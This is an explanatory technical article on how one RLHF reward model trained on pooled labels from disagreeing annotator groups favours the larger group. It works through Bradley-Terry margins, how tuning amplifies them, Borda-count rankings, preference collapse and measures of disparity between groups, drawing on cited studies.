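# Experiments on a single reward model trained on annotator groups who disagree

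## How one reward model is trained on many people's preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) tunes a language model so that its responses match what people prefer. People compare pairs of responses, and a second model, the reward model, learns from those comparisons to score any response. Further training then pushes the language model towards responses that score highly. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which developers fit one reward model to the judgements of all the people they hired and tune the language model against it. A *single reward model* is a scoring function fitted to everyone's labels and used for every user. *Pooled training* means fitting it to all the labels together, without telling it who gave which label. This works well when people want roughly the same thing, but when they don't, one score has to represent all of them,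 and the tuned model may serve some of them badly.

### From comparisons to scores

A reward model is trained on preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt, two responses to it, and a record of which response an annotator (also called a labeller or rater) chose. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries. Someone asked who the South African president was. One model answered Jacob Zuma. Another answered Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the annotator chose the second answer. Few people would disagree with that choice, but many pairs contain a blunt answer and a cautious one, or a short answer and a long one, and the choice between them depends on the annotator.

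In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, about 40 contractors ranked four to nine responses to each prompt. Each ranking gave a comparison for every pair of responses in it, or 6 to 36 comparisons. Two contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time.

The reward model is usually itself a language model, with its last layer replaced by one that returns a single number, $r(x, y)$, for a prompt $x$ and a response $y$. Getting from choices to numbers takes an assumption about how people choose. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

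$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad z = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$$

The left side is the probability that an annotator prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead for $y_1$ gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. Adding ten points to the score of every response to a prompt changes none of these probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between scores.

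Training then looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Writing $y_w$ for the chosen response and $y_l$ for the rejected one, it minimises the loss

$$L(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where the average runs over all pairs in the data. A pair costs 0.13 if the reward model puts the chosen response two points ahead, and 2.13 if it puts it two points behind, so confident mistakes are expensive. Each term contains a prompt and two responses. Nothing in it identifies the annotator.

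### From scores to behaviour

In this setting the language model goes by the name of *policy*, written $\pi(y \mid x)$: a rule that gives every possible response to a prompt some probability. Tuning looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average score of the policy's responses. The second is a penalty for moving away from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and the *KL weight* β sets the strength of the penalty. A reward model is reliable only on text similar to what annotators compared, so without the penalty the policy can drift towards responses that score highly but that nobody wants. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) still describes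 the typical pipeline as training a reward model and then applying an optimisation algorithm such as PPO or the newer GRPO.

The objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

with $Z(x)$ a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The solution shows how much hangs on β. If one response leads another by a single point, tuning multiplies the odds in its favour by $e^{1/\beta}$, which is 2.7 when β is 1 and about 22,000 when β is 0.1. A modest lead in score can therefore become near-certainty in what the model writes.

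*Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO; Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) solves this equation for the reward and puts the result into the Bradley-Terry loss, which then becomes a loss on the policy. DPO thus aims at the same optimal policy without a separate reward model, but everyone's labels still go into one loss.

### Annotator groups and their shares

The Bradley-Terry formula has a single reward function $r$, so fitting it to all the annotators' labels amounts to assuming that they all choose by the same mechanism, as Liu and colleagues point out. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call the annotator's identity *hidden context*, because it affects the label but is never given to the reward model.

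An *annotator group* is a set of annotators whom one treats as having preferences in common, whether because of age or income, because of some shared taste, or because an experimenter wrote the taste down as a rule. If group $u$ prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability $p_u$, the pooled labels prefer it with probability

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sum_u \eta_u\, p_u(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)$$

which is how Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, set the problem up. The weight $\eta_u$ is the *group share*, the fraction of the training labels that comes from group $u$. Suppose one group supplies 80% of the labels and picks $y_1$ nine times in ten, while the other picks it two times in ten. The pooled data then favour $y_1$ at 76%, a figure that describes neither group.

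A group's share is based on the number of labels, not people, so a few annotators who label many items can outweigh several who label only a few. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) reports that the 18 annotators of the Gab Hate Corpus, a collection of social media posts with hate-speech labels, labelled an average of 4,807 posts each, with a standard deviation of 3,185.

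A *numerical minority* is a group that supplies fewer labels than the rest, whether or not its preferences are unusual. Suppose three groups supply 40%, 30% and 30% of the labels, and the first prefers long answers while the other two prefer short ones. The first group is the largest, but 60% of the labels go against its preference on every pair that compares a long answer with a short one. A group that supplies 5% of the labels and has the same preferences as everyone else has no conflict with the pooled labels. With only two groups, each differs from the other by the same amount, so only their shares distinguish them. Being a numerical minority does not determine which group ends up with the lowest reward, so that has to be measured.

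How much a group loses also depends on what is at stake for it, but a label records only which response the annotator preferred. In a hypothetical example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company tunes a college admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers. Most of them come from high-income families and would rather read about other things than the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot therefore learns to mention the grant less. Most users benefit slightly, but low-income students lose information they need to see how they could afford college.

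### Where the question came from

The concern about discarding disagreement between annotators is older than chatbots tuned by RLHF. People who build classifiers for toxic or hateful text commonly ask several annotators to label each item and then keep the majority's label. This removes careless labels when they are in the minority, but it also discards the judgement of an annotator who read the text attentively and disagreed with the majority.

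Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021), in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, tested how evenly majority labels represent annotators. They compared each annotator with the majority on eight labelling tasks using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. When labelling disgust, 27 of 82 annotators scored below 0.3. The sentiment dataset also recorded annotators' demographics, and there White annotators averaged 0.42 and Black annotators 0.37. This difference was statistically significant, but differences by gender and political affiliation were not. It was also small compared with the standard deviation within each group, about 0.26, so agreement with the majority varies far more within each group than between the two.

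When annotators disagree about hate speech, the outvoted ones may know most about the harm. *When the Majority is Wrong* (Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, 2023) argues that the people a statement targets are well placed to judge whether it is harmful, but may be a small fraction of the annotator pool. Safety labelling for chatbots has the same difficulty. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) had a demographically mixed pool of raters judge 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot, and kept the ratings of 104 raters who had each judged every conversation. The majority verdict differed from a safety expert's on 34% of the conversations, nearly always because only the expert saw a danger. This compares a crowd with experts rather than one social group with another, but it shows how much a "true" safety label depends on who is asked.

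*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) studies HateXplain, a dataset in which three crowdworkers labelled each of 20,148 posts as hate speech, offensive or normal. The annotators disagreed on 950 of the test posts. On 405 of those (42.6%), they all chose either "hate speech" or "offensive", so they differed only over how bad the post was. A classifier trained on majority labels reached about 80% accuracy on the posts where annotators agreed and 58% on the disputed ones. Training on the vote proportions instead made no real difference. Giving each of 106 annotators a separate output layer widened the gap, with 83% accuracy on the agreed posts and 55% on the disputed ones.

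Some of that drop is expected, because predictions on a disputed post are still scored against the majority's label, and a post that divides three people is probably hard to classify by any method. The result for separate output layers also fits poorly with the finding by Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues that modelling annotators individually did as well as or better than using majority labels on seven tasks. Muhumuza and colleagues average the 106 outputs into one prediction, which they acknowledge can lose minority judgements at the last step.

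The disagreements in HateXplain may reflect real differences of judgement. Annotators also marked the words that led them to their label, and 58% of the pairs who split between "hate speech" and "offensive" marked largely the same words, which suggests that they had not read carelessly. But with three annotators per post and no information about who they were, Muhumuza and colleagues cannot rule out that a two-to-one split is one person's mistake, let alone show that some group is regularly outvoted. They hypothesise that RLHF reward models have the same problem, but did not test any.

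Pooled training includes every annotator's label in the loss instead of taking a vote on each item. Gordon, Patel and colleagues observed in *Jury Learning* (2022) that, for classifiers, this is not enough to protect smaller groups, because training on individual labels still lowers the loss by predicting the largest group's opinions. They proposed letting the developer choose whose predicted judgements count, as one would pick a jury. When 18 moderators of online communities picked juries for a toxicity classifier, 14% of its classifications changed.

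*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), a survey, argues under one heading that "A single reward function cannot represent a diverse society of humans". It counts this among the problems that no improvement within RLHF could fully solve, and reasons that the majority's preferences prevail because current methods treat differences between annotators as noise. At the end of that year, Siththaranjan and colleagues described mathematically what pooled training does to hidden context, and in 2024 MaxMin-RLHF claimed that a single reward model cannot align with diverse groups. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, imagines 60% of annotators who like direct answers and 40% who like caveats, and expects the tuned model to be direct with everyone.

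That example is an illustration, and the survey's own evidence is weaker than its heading suggests. It cites agreement rates between 63% and 77%, including InstructGPT's, but such rates can arise in very different ways. Annotators would agree 72.6% of the time if they all shared one set of preferences and each label followed it 84% of the time. The same rate would arise if they formed two equal-sized, perfectly consistent camps that wanted opposite responses on 55% of pairs. A single reward model can fit the first group well but not the second. Real labels probably reflect both random error and consistent disagreement. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that, in experiments on two datasets of human feedback, leaving out highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts, so some apparent disagreement over values may come from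 people who have no settled view.

To tell these situations apart, the experimenter must measure each group separately, and must either know the groups' preferences or have labels that identify their annotators. The experiments were designed to meet these requirements and to show whom a model tuned on everyone's labels serves worse, by how much, and why.

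## Why pooled training favours the larger group

Pooled training favours the larger group mostly because of arithmetic, which a single pair of responses can illustrate. Suppose one group supplies 80% of the labels and prefers response A to response B with probability 0.9, while a second group supplies the other 20% and prefers A with probability 0.1. A reward model fitted to the first group alone would score A above B by log(0.9/0.1), or 2.20 points, and one fitted to the second alone would score A below B by the same amount. A model trained on the pooled labels has to use one score difference for both groups.

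### The fitted margin

The pooled labels prefer A with probability $p = 0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74$. Write $m$ for the margin $r(A) - r(B)$. The expected loss on this pair is

$$-p \log \sigma(m) - (1-p)\log\big(1-\sigma(m)\big)$$

and its derivative is $\sigma(m) - p$. The loss is therefore lowest where $\sigma(m) = p$, which gives

$$m = \log\frac{p}{1-p} = \log\frac{0.74}{0.26} = 1.05$$

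The fitted margin is the log-odds of the mixture, so adding more labels in the same proportions brings the fit closer to 1.05 rather than to +2.20 or −2.20.

The two groups' contributions to the derivative cancel at the minimum, where $0.8\,(0.9 - 0.74) = 0.2\,(0.74 - 0.1)$. The average minority label contributes 0.64 to the gradient and the average majority label only 0.16, so training responds more strongly to each label from the group it fits badly. But there are four times as many majority labels, so the contributions balance with A still scored well above B. The majority's average loss is 0.41, not much worse than the 0.33 it would have with its own reward model. The minority's average loss is 1.24, which is worse than the 0.69 it would have with an uninformative reward model that gave A and B the same score.

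Which group's preference wins depends on how consistently each group chooses as well as on its size. If 60% of the labels came from people who preferred A with probability 0.6, and 40% from people who preferred B with probability 0.9, only 40% of the pooled labels would favour A, and the smaller group's preference would win. The larger group is certain to win a pair only if its choices are at least as consistent as the smaller group's.

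With more than two responses, the fit is usually only approximate. If there is a third response, C, and the majority ranks them A, B, C with 2.20 points between neighbours, while the minority ranks them the other way round, then A wins 74% of the pooled comparisons with B, and B wins 74% of those with C. Bradley-Terry margins add up, so A should lead C by 2.09 points and win 89% of their comparisons. No three scores can reproduce all three percentages, because A actually wins only 79% against C, since the minority supplies a fifth of the labels and still favours C.

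Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that a single Bradley-Terry model cannot, in general, represent a mixture of such models. Chakraborty and colleagues place the minimum of the pooled loss at the mixture itself, which is right for one pair of responses but not, in general, for a whole set. Training instead finds the single Bradley-Terry model closest to the labels in KL divergence. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, show that this model reproduces each response's average win rate, apart from a correction for regularisation. In the example, the best-fitting scores give A a 69% chance of beating B and an 84% chance of beating C. The true figures are 74% and 79%, which have the same average.

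### How tuning enlarges the margin

A margin of 1.05 still carries a trace of the minority, since it corresponds to B winning 26% of comparisons. Whether any of that reaches the user depends on the KL weight. If the starting model writes A and B equally often, the tuned policy's odds in favour of A are

$$e^{m/\beta} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

At β = 1 the policy writes A 74% of the time, the same rate at which the labels favour A. At β = 0.1 the odds are about 35,000 to 1, so the policy writes A more than 99.99% of the time, and tuning has removed the minority preference that the pooled reward had already weakened.

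*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) derives the same rule and reports that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the population's preferences to a power between 10 and 100. This can matter even when the majority is small. In the table, the two groups' preferences stay at 0.9 and 0.1, and only the larger group's share changes.

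| Larger group's share | Labels favouring A (and policy at β = 1) | Policy at β = 0.1 | Policy at β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 50.8% | 58% | 96% |
| 60% | 58% | 96% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 74% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that some developers take a majority vote on each pair before fitting a model. In the 80/20 example, a vote among enough annotators would turn the 74% into 100%, removing the minority's preferences from the data before tuning began.

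This sharpening can be desirable. If every annotator preferred A with probability 0.74, because A is somewhat better and people are careless, everyone would want a policy that nearly always writes A. Slocum and colleagues make this argument about HH-RLHF, a dataset in which people compared chatbot responses for helpfulness and harmlessness. Raters disagreed on 37% of its comparisons, and much of that disagreement may be random error. When there is a real minority, however, the same sharpening harms that group. The difference between this policy and the one best for the group is called the alignment gap.

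### The agreement ceiling

Accuracy shows the same conflict without any reference to tuning. Let two groups judge the same pairs, and let each have a definite favourite in every pair. The *disagreement rate* $d$ is the fraction of pairs on which their favourites differ. Where the groups agree, a reward model can be right for both. Where they differ, it can put only one response ahead, so it is right for one group and wrong for the other, and the average of their two accuracies is one half. Over all pairs, the average group accuracy can be no higher than

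$$(1-d)\cdot 1 + d\cdot\tfrac{1}{2} = 1 - \tfrac{d}{2}$$

This is the *agreement ceiling*. It is 70% if the groups disagree on 60% of pairs. A bigger reward model, more data or different group shares will not raise it, because the ceiling follows only from the fact that a single score ranks two responses in one order. Random label errors lower the attainable figure further.

The shares do affect how much of that total each group gets. With 80% of the labels from one group, the pooled loss is lowest when the reward model ranks the majority's favourite first on every disputed pair. Accuracy is then 100% for the majority and $1-d$, or 40%, for the minority. Splitting the disputed pairs evenly would give each group 70%, but would lower accuracy over all the labels from 88% to 70%. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would choose the first reward model.

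The minority's 40% accuracy is well below the roughly 50% expected if training had learned nothing about this group, which means the reward model has learned preferences that run against the group's own. Improving the model for the majority can lower the minority's accuracy. A reward model that is right for the majority 80% of the time, on disputed and undisputed pairs alike, is right for the minority on $0.4 \times 0.8 + 0.6 \times 0.2$ = 44% of pairs, while one that is always right for the majority is right for the minority on only 40%. This tradeoff occurs whenever $d$ is above one half. When $d$ is below one half, the minority's accuracy stays above 50% even if the model is wrong for the minority on every disputed pair, so accuracy above chance is weak evidence that a reward model serves a group well.

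*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) derives a related limit on how well one reward model can reflect a divided vote if it only picks the better response in each pair. The most accurate such model always picks the majority's answer. If a fraction $p$ of people prefer the first response, the squared difference between the model's verdict (1 or 0) and the vote is at least the smaller of $p^2$ and $(1-p)^2$, which is 0.068 for a 74% vote. The experiments then estimated the vote as the fraction of several reward models that preferred a response. Two to four models were enough to get below the single-model limit on every dataset. The limit does not apply to a single model's reward margin, since a margin of 1.05 encodes a 74% vote exactly.

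### What comparisons leave out

So far both groups have cared equally, but in the Pell Grant example of Siththaranjan and colleagues they do not. Suppose 80% of the labels come from students with high-income families, who lose 1 point of utility when the chatbot mentions the grant, and 20% from low-income students, who gain 20. Mentioning the grant then raises average utility by $0.2 \times 20 - 0.8 \times 1 = 3.2$ points. But if everyone chooses the answer they prefer, 80% of the labels favour leaving it out. At β = 0.1, with a starting model that is equally likely to mention the grant or leave it out, the tuned chatbot mentions it about once in a million answers.

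Noise in people's choices weakens this effect slightly. If students choose according to the Bradley-Terry model, the high-income students have so little at stake that they pick the answer without the grant only 73% of the time, while the low-income students almost always pick the answer with it. The pooled labels then favour omission at 58%, and the tuned chatbot omits the grant in 97% of answers. If the majority's loss had been less than about half a point, its labels would have been random enough for the minority to decide the result. But the low-income students' choices can hardly become more consistent. Raising their gain from 20 points to 2,000 would therefore leave the labels almost unchanged, even though the average benefit of mentioning the grant would rise to about 399 points.

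With two responses, the pooled ranking is a majority vote over labels. For larger sets, Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that reward learning with hidden context ranks responses by a voting rule called the *Borda count*. A response's Borda count is the probability that a random annotator prefers it to a random alternative. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. At the minimum of the loss, the derivative with respect to each score is zero, so each response's predicted average win rate equals its observed one, which is its Borda count. The predicted win rate rises with the score, so scores and Borda counts put the responses in the same order. The proof assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can give each response any score. Shirali and colleagues show that DPO ranks responses in the same way.

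The Borda count ranks responses by where they stand among each person's alternatives, not by how much each person values them. This can work against a majority as well as a minority. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, response *a* is worth 10 to 60% of people and nothing to the rest, response *b* is worth 3 to 90% of people and 1 to the others, and response *c* is worth 2 to everyone. A 60% majority prefers *a* to each alternative, and *a* has the highest average utility (6, against 2.8 for *b*). Yet *b* comes first in the pooled ranking because 90% of people prefer it to *c*. The larger group therefore wins when there are only two responses, but with more, a broadly acceptable response can rank above the majority's favourite.

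Shirali and colleagues call one version of this mediocrity promotion. Of three equal groups of readers, the first values a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. The second group's values are reversed, and the third values a medium summary at 1 and the others at 0. Medium summaries have the lowest average value, but they win 50.3% of their comparisons and so rank first. With a uniform starting model and β = 0.1, this small lead would make them about 36% of the tuned model's output, whereas a policy tuned on average reward would produce them less than 2% of the time. Shirali and colleagues also applied the idea to a Pew Research Center survey in which 5,101 people said how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle. After estimating rewards for each political group, they found that the answer with the highest Borda count was only the second or third choice of every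 group.

The reward model's ranking also depends on which responses are compared. In another of their examples, two equal groups disagree about two responses, and raising a third response's frequency among the alternatives from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the first two. This happens even with unlimited data, so collecting more labels would not prevent it. Procaccia and colleagues found a similar sensitivity when they had language models judge answers to one prompt and then added near-copies of existing answers. The copies changed the rewards significantly more under standard training than under a version that gives similar answers less weight. An experiment that varies group shares therefore has to hold the responses fixed, or researchers may mistake the effect of the responses for the effect of the shares.

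The Borda count is not always a bad rule. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that pooled training ranks responses by average utility if hidden context adds independent noise with the same, reasonably well-behaved distribution to every response's utility. They also note that giving less weight to extreme utilities can be a safeguard, because a policy that catered to whoever felt most strongly could be dangerous. Work on distortion examines how much average utility the rule can lose.

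A better way of fitting the same labels would not solve the problem. In a second pair of populations, half the people prefer response *b* to response *a*, and *a* has a utility of 0 for everyone. In the first population, *b* has a utility of 3 for its supporters and −1 for its opponents, an average of 1. In the second, the utilities are 1 and −3, an average of −1. The two populations produce identical labels, but *b* has the higher average utility only in the first. Siththaranjan and colleagues use this case to prove that no algorithm can always recover the order of average utilities from anonymous comparisons. Procaccia and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for people who choose with Bradley-Terry noise. They show that even with unlimited data from two annotators, the error in the estimated average reward can be arbitrarily large, although they note that a mixture can become identifiable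 when there are enough different responses.

Siththaranjan and colleagues first tested the theory on artificial data. Each response was a number between 0 and 1. Its utility was the number itself below 0.8, and above 0.8 it was twice the number for half the population and zero for the other half. Average utility therefore rises steadily across the whole range. The learned utilities instead followed the Borda count, which drops at 0.8. A response at 0.9 has the same Borda count as one at 0.4.

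Their second experiment used HH-RLHF and three reward models built on Llama-2-7B, a language model from Meta. The hidden context was the labelling criterion, helpfulness or harmlessness, rather than the annotator's group. They used the models to score pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, and counted how often the harmful response scored higher than the safe one.

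| Labels used for training | Harmful response preferred | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, pooled | 25.1% | 68.2% |

Pooling lowered the reward model's accuracy on helpfulness by 4.4 points and made it nearly seven times as likely to prefer a harmful answer as a model trained on harmlessness alone. An alternative method estimates a spread of scores for each response and uses the low end. It reduced the rate of preferring harmful answers to 13.4%, with 66.2% accuracy on helpfulness.

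This is good evidence that pooling two conflicting criteria compromises both, but the researchers had to alter the data to produce it. In the original data, harmful requests mostly carried harmlessness labels, so reward models could learn from the prompt which criterion to apply. To remove this cue, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the dataset by the opposite criterion. GPT-3.5 agreed with the human labels only 63% of the time when it used the same criterion. The experiment also has no numerical minority, and the researchers did not use the reward model to tune a chatbot. The unmodified data suggest that two sets of preferences can share one reward model without much conflict if the prompt reveals which set applies.

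### Preference collapse

Even a reward model that captured the population's preferences exactly would not guarantee a policy that reflects them. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, trace a further bias to the KL penalty, which ties the policy to a starting model that has preferences of its own. For two responses, the exact solution of the tuning objective gives

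$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)} \times \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The policy matches the labels only if β is 1 and the starting model writes both responses equally often. In the 80/20 example, if β is 1 but the starting model favours A by 99 to 1, the tuned policy writes A 99.6% of the time instead of 74%. If the starting model gives a response zero probability, the tuned policy will never write it, whatever the reward. Xiao and colleagues use the term *preference collapse* for the extreme case in which the model disregards the minority's preference entirely.

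The starting model's bias can also favour the minority. At β = 1, a starting model that writes A only 10% of the time would lead to a policy that writes it 24% of the time, even though most annotators prefer A. At β = 0.1, the same starting model would lead to a policy that writes A more than 99.9% of the time. For B to keep its 26% share at this β, the starting model would have to favour B by about 12,000 to 1. Changing the KL weight alone cannot remove both distortions, because a small β magnifies the majority's lead and a large one preserves more of the starting model's bias.

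To see how strongly starting models favour one response over another, Xiao and colleagues generated two responses to each prompt with Llama-2-7B and with OPT-1.3B, a smaller model. The starting model's relative probabilities for the two were very often close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's preferences were spread more evenly. The researchers suggest that length is partly responsible, since a response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities (tokens are the word fragments a model writes one at a time) and shrinks quickly as the response gets longer. This limits what the finding means for groups, because a model can phrase each opinion in many ways, and two responses can differ enormously in probability even when the opinions they express do not. Preference collapse between individual responses was common in these tests, but the researchers did not measure collapse between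 viewpoints.

The proposed correction replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for varied output. The policy maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y) - \log \pi(y \mid x)\big]$$

which equals a constant minus the KL divergence between $\pi$ and the distribution proportional to $e^{r(x,y)}$. The best policy is therefore that distribution, and in the 80/20 example it writes A 74% of the time whatever the starting model prefers. Xiao and colleagues call the bonus a *preference-matching regulariser*.

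The new bonus worked badly when it was applied to every possible string, because most strings are gibberish and the reward model's scores for gibberish are unreliable. On OPT-1.3B, perplexity rose from about 7 to 2,344 (lower values generally mean more natural text). A conditional version therefore uses the bonus only for responses that are reasonably probable under the starting model, and keeps the KL penalty for the rest. With β at 1, this version reduced the mismatch between the policy's preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57 on Llama-2-7B, and from 1.17 to 0.89 on OPT-1.3B, measured as a KL divergence on which zero is a perfect match. On Llama-2-7B, perplexity rose from 4.82 to 5.64, and the average response grew from 108 tokens to 254. The measured diversity of the output fell, although the bonus is meant to increase it.

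The paper's headline figure for OPT-1.3B is a larger improvement, 41%, but it comes from a run with β = 0.1. The target in these experiments is the reward divided by β, so in that run a 74% preference becomes a target of over 99.99%. Matching that target would not help a minority, so the runs at β = 1 are the relevant ones.

Slocum and colleagues keep the starting model and split the KL penalty in two, with a weight α on diversity and a separate weight β on staying close to the starting model. This raises the starting model's odds to the power β/α and the labels' odds to the power 1/α. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, a starting model that writes A 10% of the time becomes a policy that writes it 70% of the time, close to the labels' 74%. In practice, they got the best results with α between β and 1, because quality declined as output became more varied.

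Both corrections aim for a policy whose output is proportional to the pooled preferences, but matching those proportions is not the same as serving each group. In the 80/20 example, such a policy gives every user A 74% of the time, so users in the minority get the response they favour about a quarter of the time, and users in the majority get B just as often. The policy also reproduces omissions that most labels favour. If 80% of the labels favour leaving out the Pell Grant, a proportional chatbot mentions it in a fifth of its answers, and the low-income students who need it are no more likely to see it than anyone else.

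## How the gap between groups is measured

A gap between groups can appear in the labels, the reward model's scores or the tuned model's outputs. Its size can change from one stage to the next, so researchers use different measures at each stage.

### Disagreement in the labels

*Total variation distance* is half the sum of the absolute differences between two probability distributions. A comparison has only two outcomes, so for groups $i$ and $j$ judging one pair of responses it reduces to

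$$\mathrm{TV}(p_i, p_j) = |p_i - p_j|$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that group $i$ prefers the first response. Chakraborty and colleagues use this distance to define the diversity between two groups. In the 80/20 example, where the majority prefers response A with probability 0.9 and the minority with probability 0.1, it is 0.8.

The distance includes any difference in how often two groups choose a response, even if both prefer the same one. Groups that prefer A with probabilities 0.99 and 0.55 are 0.44 apart, even though the same ranking fits both. Groups at 0.51 and 0.49 are only 0.02 apart, but the disagreement rate counts them as in full conflict. Small samples also inflate the distance. If two indifferent groups each label a pair ten times, their measured proportions will differ by 0.18 on average.

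With several groups, one can draw two of them at random and ask how often their majorities favour different options. Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, call this a preference reversal:

$$R_{ij} = \Pr\big[\operatorname{sign} M^{(k)}_{ij} \neq \operatorname{sign} M^{(k')}_{ij}\big]$$

Here $i$ and $j$ are two language models, $M^{(k)}_{ij}$ is the fraction of group $k$'s votes for $i$ minus the fraction for $j$, and larger groups are more likely to be drawn. The votes came from LMArena, a website where people enter a prompt and choose between two models' answers. The site publishes no demographic data, so the groups were the prompt categories English, Polish, Russian and Chinese. The five most contested pairs of models had reversal rates of 42% to 47%.

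These figures may be too low. They match $2s(1-s)$, where $s$ is the fraction of a pair's votes that came from the languages on one side. This formula counts drawing the same language twice as agreement and can't exceed 50%. The paper's definition requires two different groups, which would raise the highest rate, for Gemini 2.0 Flash against Claude Opus 4, from 47% to 85%.

However, the evidence behind the rates is thin. That pair received 54 votes on English prompts, 17 on Polish, 10 on Russian and 5 on Chinese, and if voters have no clear preference, chance decides the majority among five of them. The comparison covered 23 models, or 253 pairs, and taking the five highest rates favours pairs where chance exaggerated the disagreement. Voters in different languages may also have similar tastes, since a model may write better English than Polish. Even if preferences do reverse between languages,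 a single reward model would not have to fail any group, because it sees the prompt and could learn to score answers differently in each language.

### Accuracy of the reward model

*Group accuracy* is the fraction of a group's held-out choices that the reward model predicts correctly:

$$a_g = \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i=1}^{n_g} \mathbf{1}\big[r(x_i, y_{w,i}) > r(x_i, y_{l,i})\big]$$

for the $n_g$ test pairs of group $g$. Overall accuracy can hide a large difference between groups. Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *PAFO*, simulated 100 users and treated the 15% with the rarest preferences as the minority. A standard reward model reached 83.2% overall, but 87.9% for the majority and only 56.7% for the minority. The plain average of the two groups is 72.3%, so it matters which average a paper reports.

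The *majority-minority difference*, here 31 points, measures the disparity directly, but it also shrinks when the majority's accuracy falls. A reward model that guessed at random would have no difference. *Worst-group accuracy*, $\min_g a_g$, avoids that problem and also works when the numerical minority is not the group that fares worst. It can still be low for reasons unrelated to sharing a reward model. If a group's members choose almost at random, no reward model will predict their choices well, even one trained on that group alone.

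Accuracy should also be compared with the agreement ceiling, the highest average accuracy a single model can reach across the groups. If two groups disagree on 60% of pairs, the ceiling is 70%, and a reward model with an average group accuracy of 66.5% has reached 95% of it. Most of its errors come from the disagreement between the groups. A model close to the ceiling may still divide those errors unfairly between them.

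The formula for the ceiling, $1 - d/2$, assumes that both groups judge the same pairs. If they don't, the best attainable accuracy must be calculated for the particular test. Zhao and colleagues ran a second simulation with 500 users, each of whom preferred one of five writing styles. Of these users, 60% preferred an academic style, 25% preferred a business style, and 5% preferred each of the other three. Every pair compared the user's preferred style with one of the other four, chosen at random.

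Pooled labels of this kind fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly, with each style's score equal to the logarithm of its share of users. A perfectly fitted reward model would therefore rank the styles by popularity. It would correctly rank all the academic users' pairs, 75% of the business users' pairs and, counting ties as half, 25% of the minority's. The standard reward model in the experiment scored 31.5% for the minority, which is higher than a perfect fit would have scored, so the low accuracy is not evidence of a failure to learn from scarce data. For the majority, it scored 78.8%, compared with 92.6% for a perfect fit.

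### Spread over many users

When there are many users and no obvious groups, researchers summarise how accuracy varies from user to user. Let $a_u$ be the accuracy for user $u$, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ over $n$ users. Zhao and colleagues report the *coefficient of variation* and the *Gini coefficient*, a measure economists use for income inequality:

$$\mathrm{CV} = \frac{\sigma}{\mu}, \qquad \mathrm{Gini} = \frac{\sum_u \sum_v |a_u - a_v|}{2n^2\mu}$$

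The coefficient of variation and the Gini coefficient are both zero when accuracy is the same for every user. For the standard reward model in the 100-user simulation, the coefficient of variation was 0.19 and the Gini coefficient was 0.10. With a mean accuracy of 83.2%, a Gini coefficient of 0.10 implies that accuracy differs by about 17 percentage points on average between two randomly chosen users.

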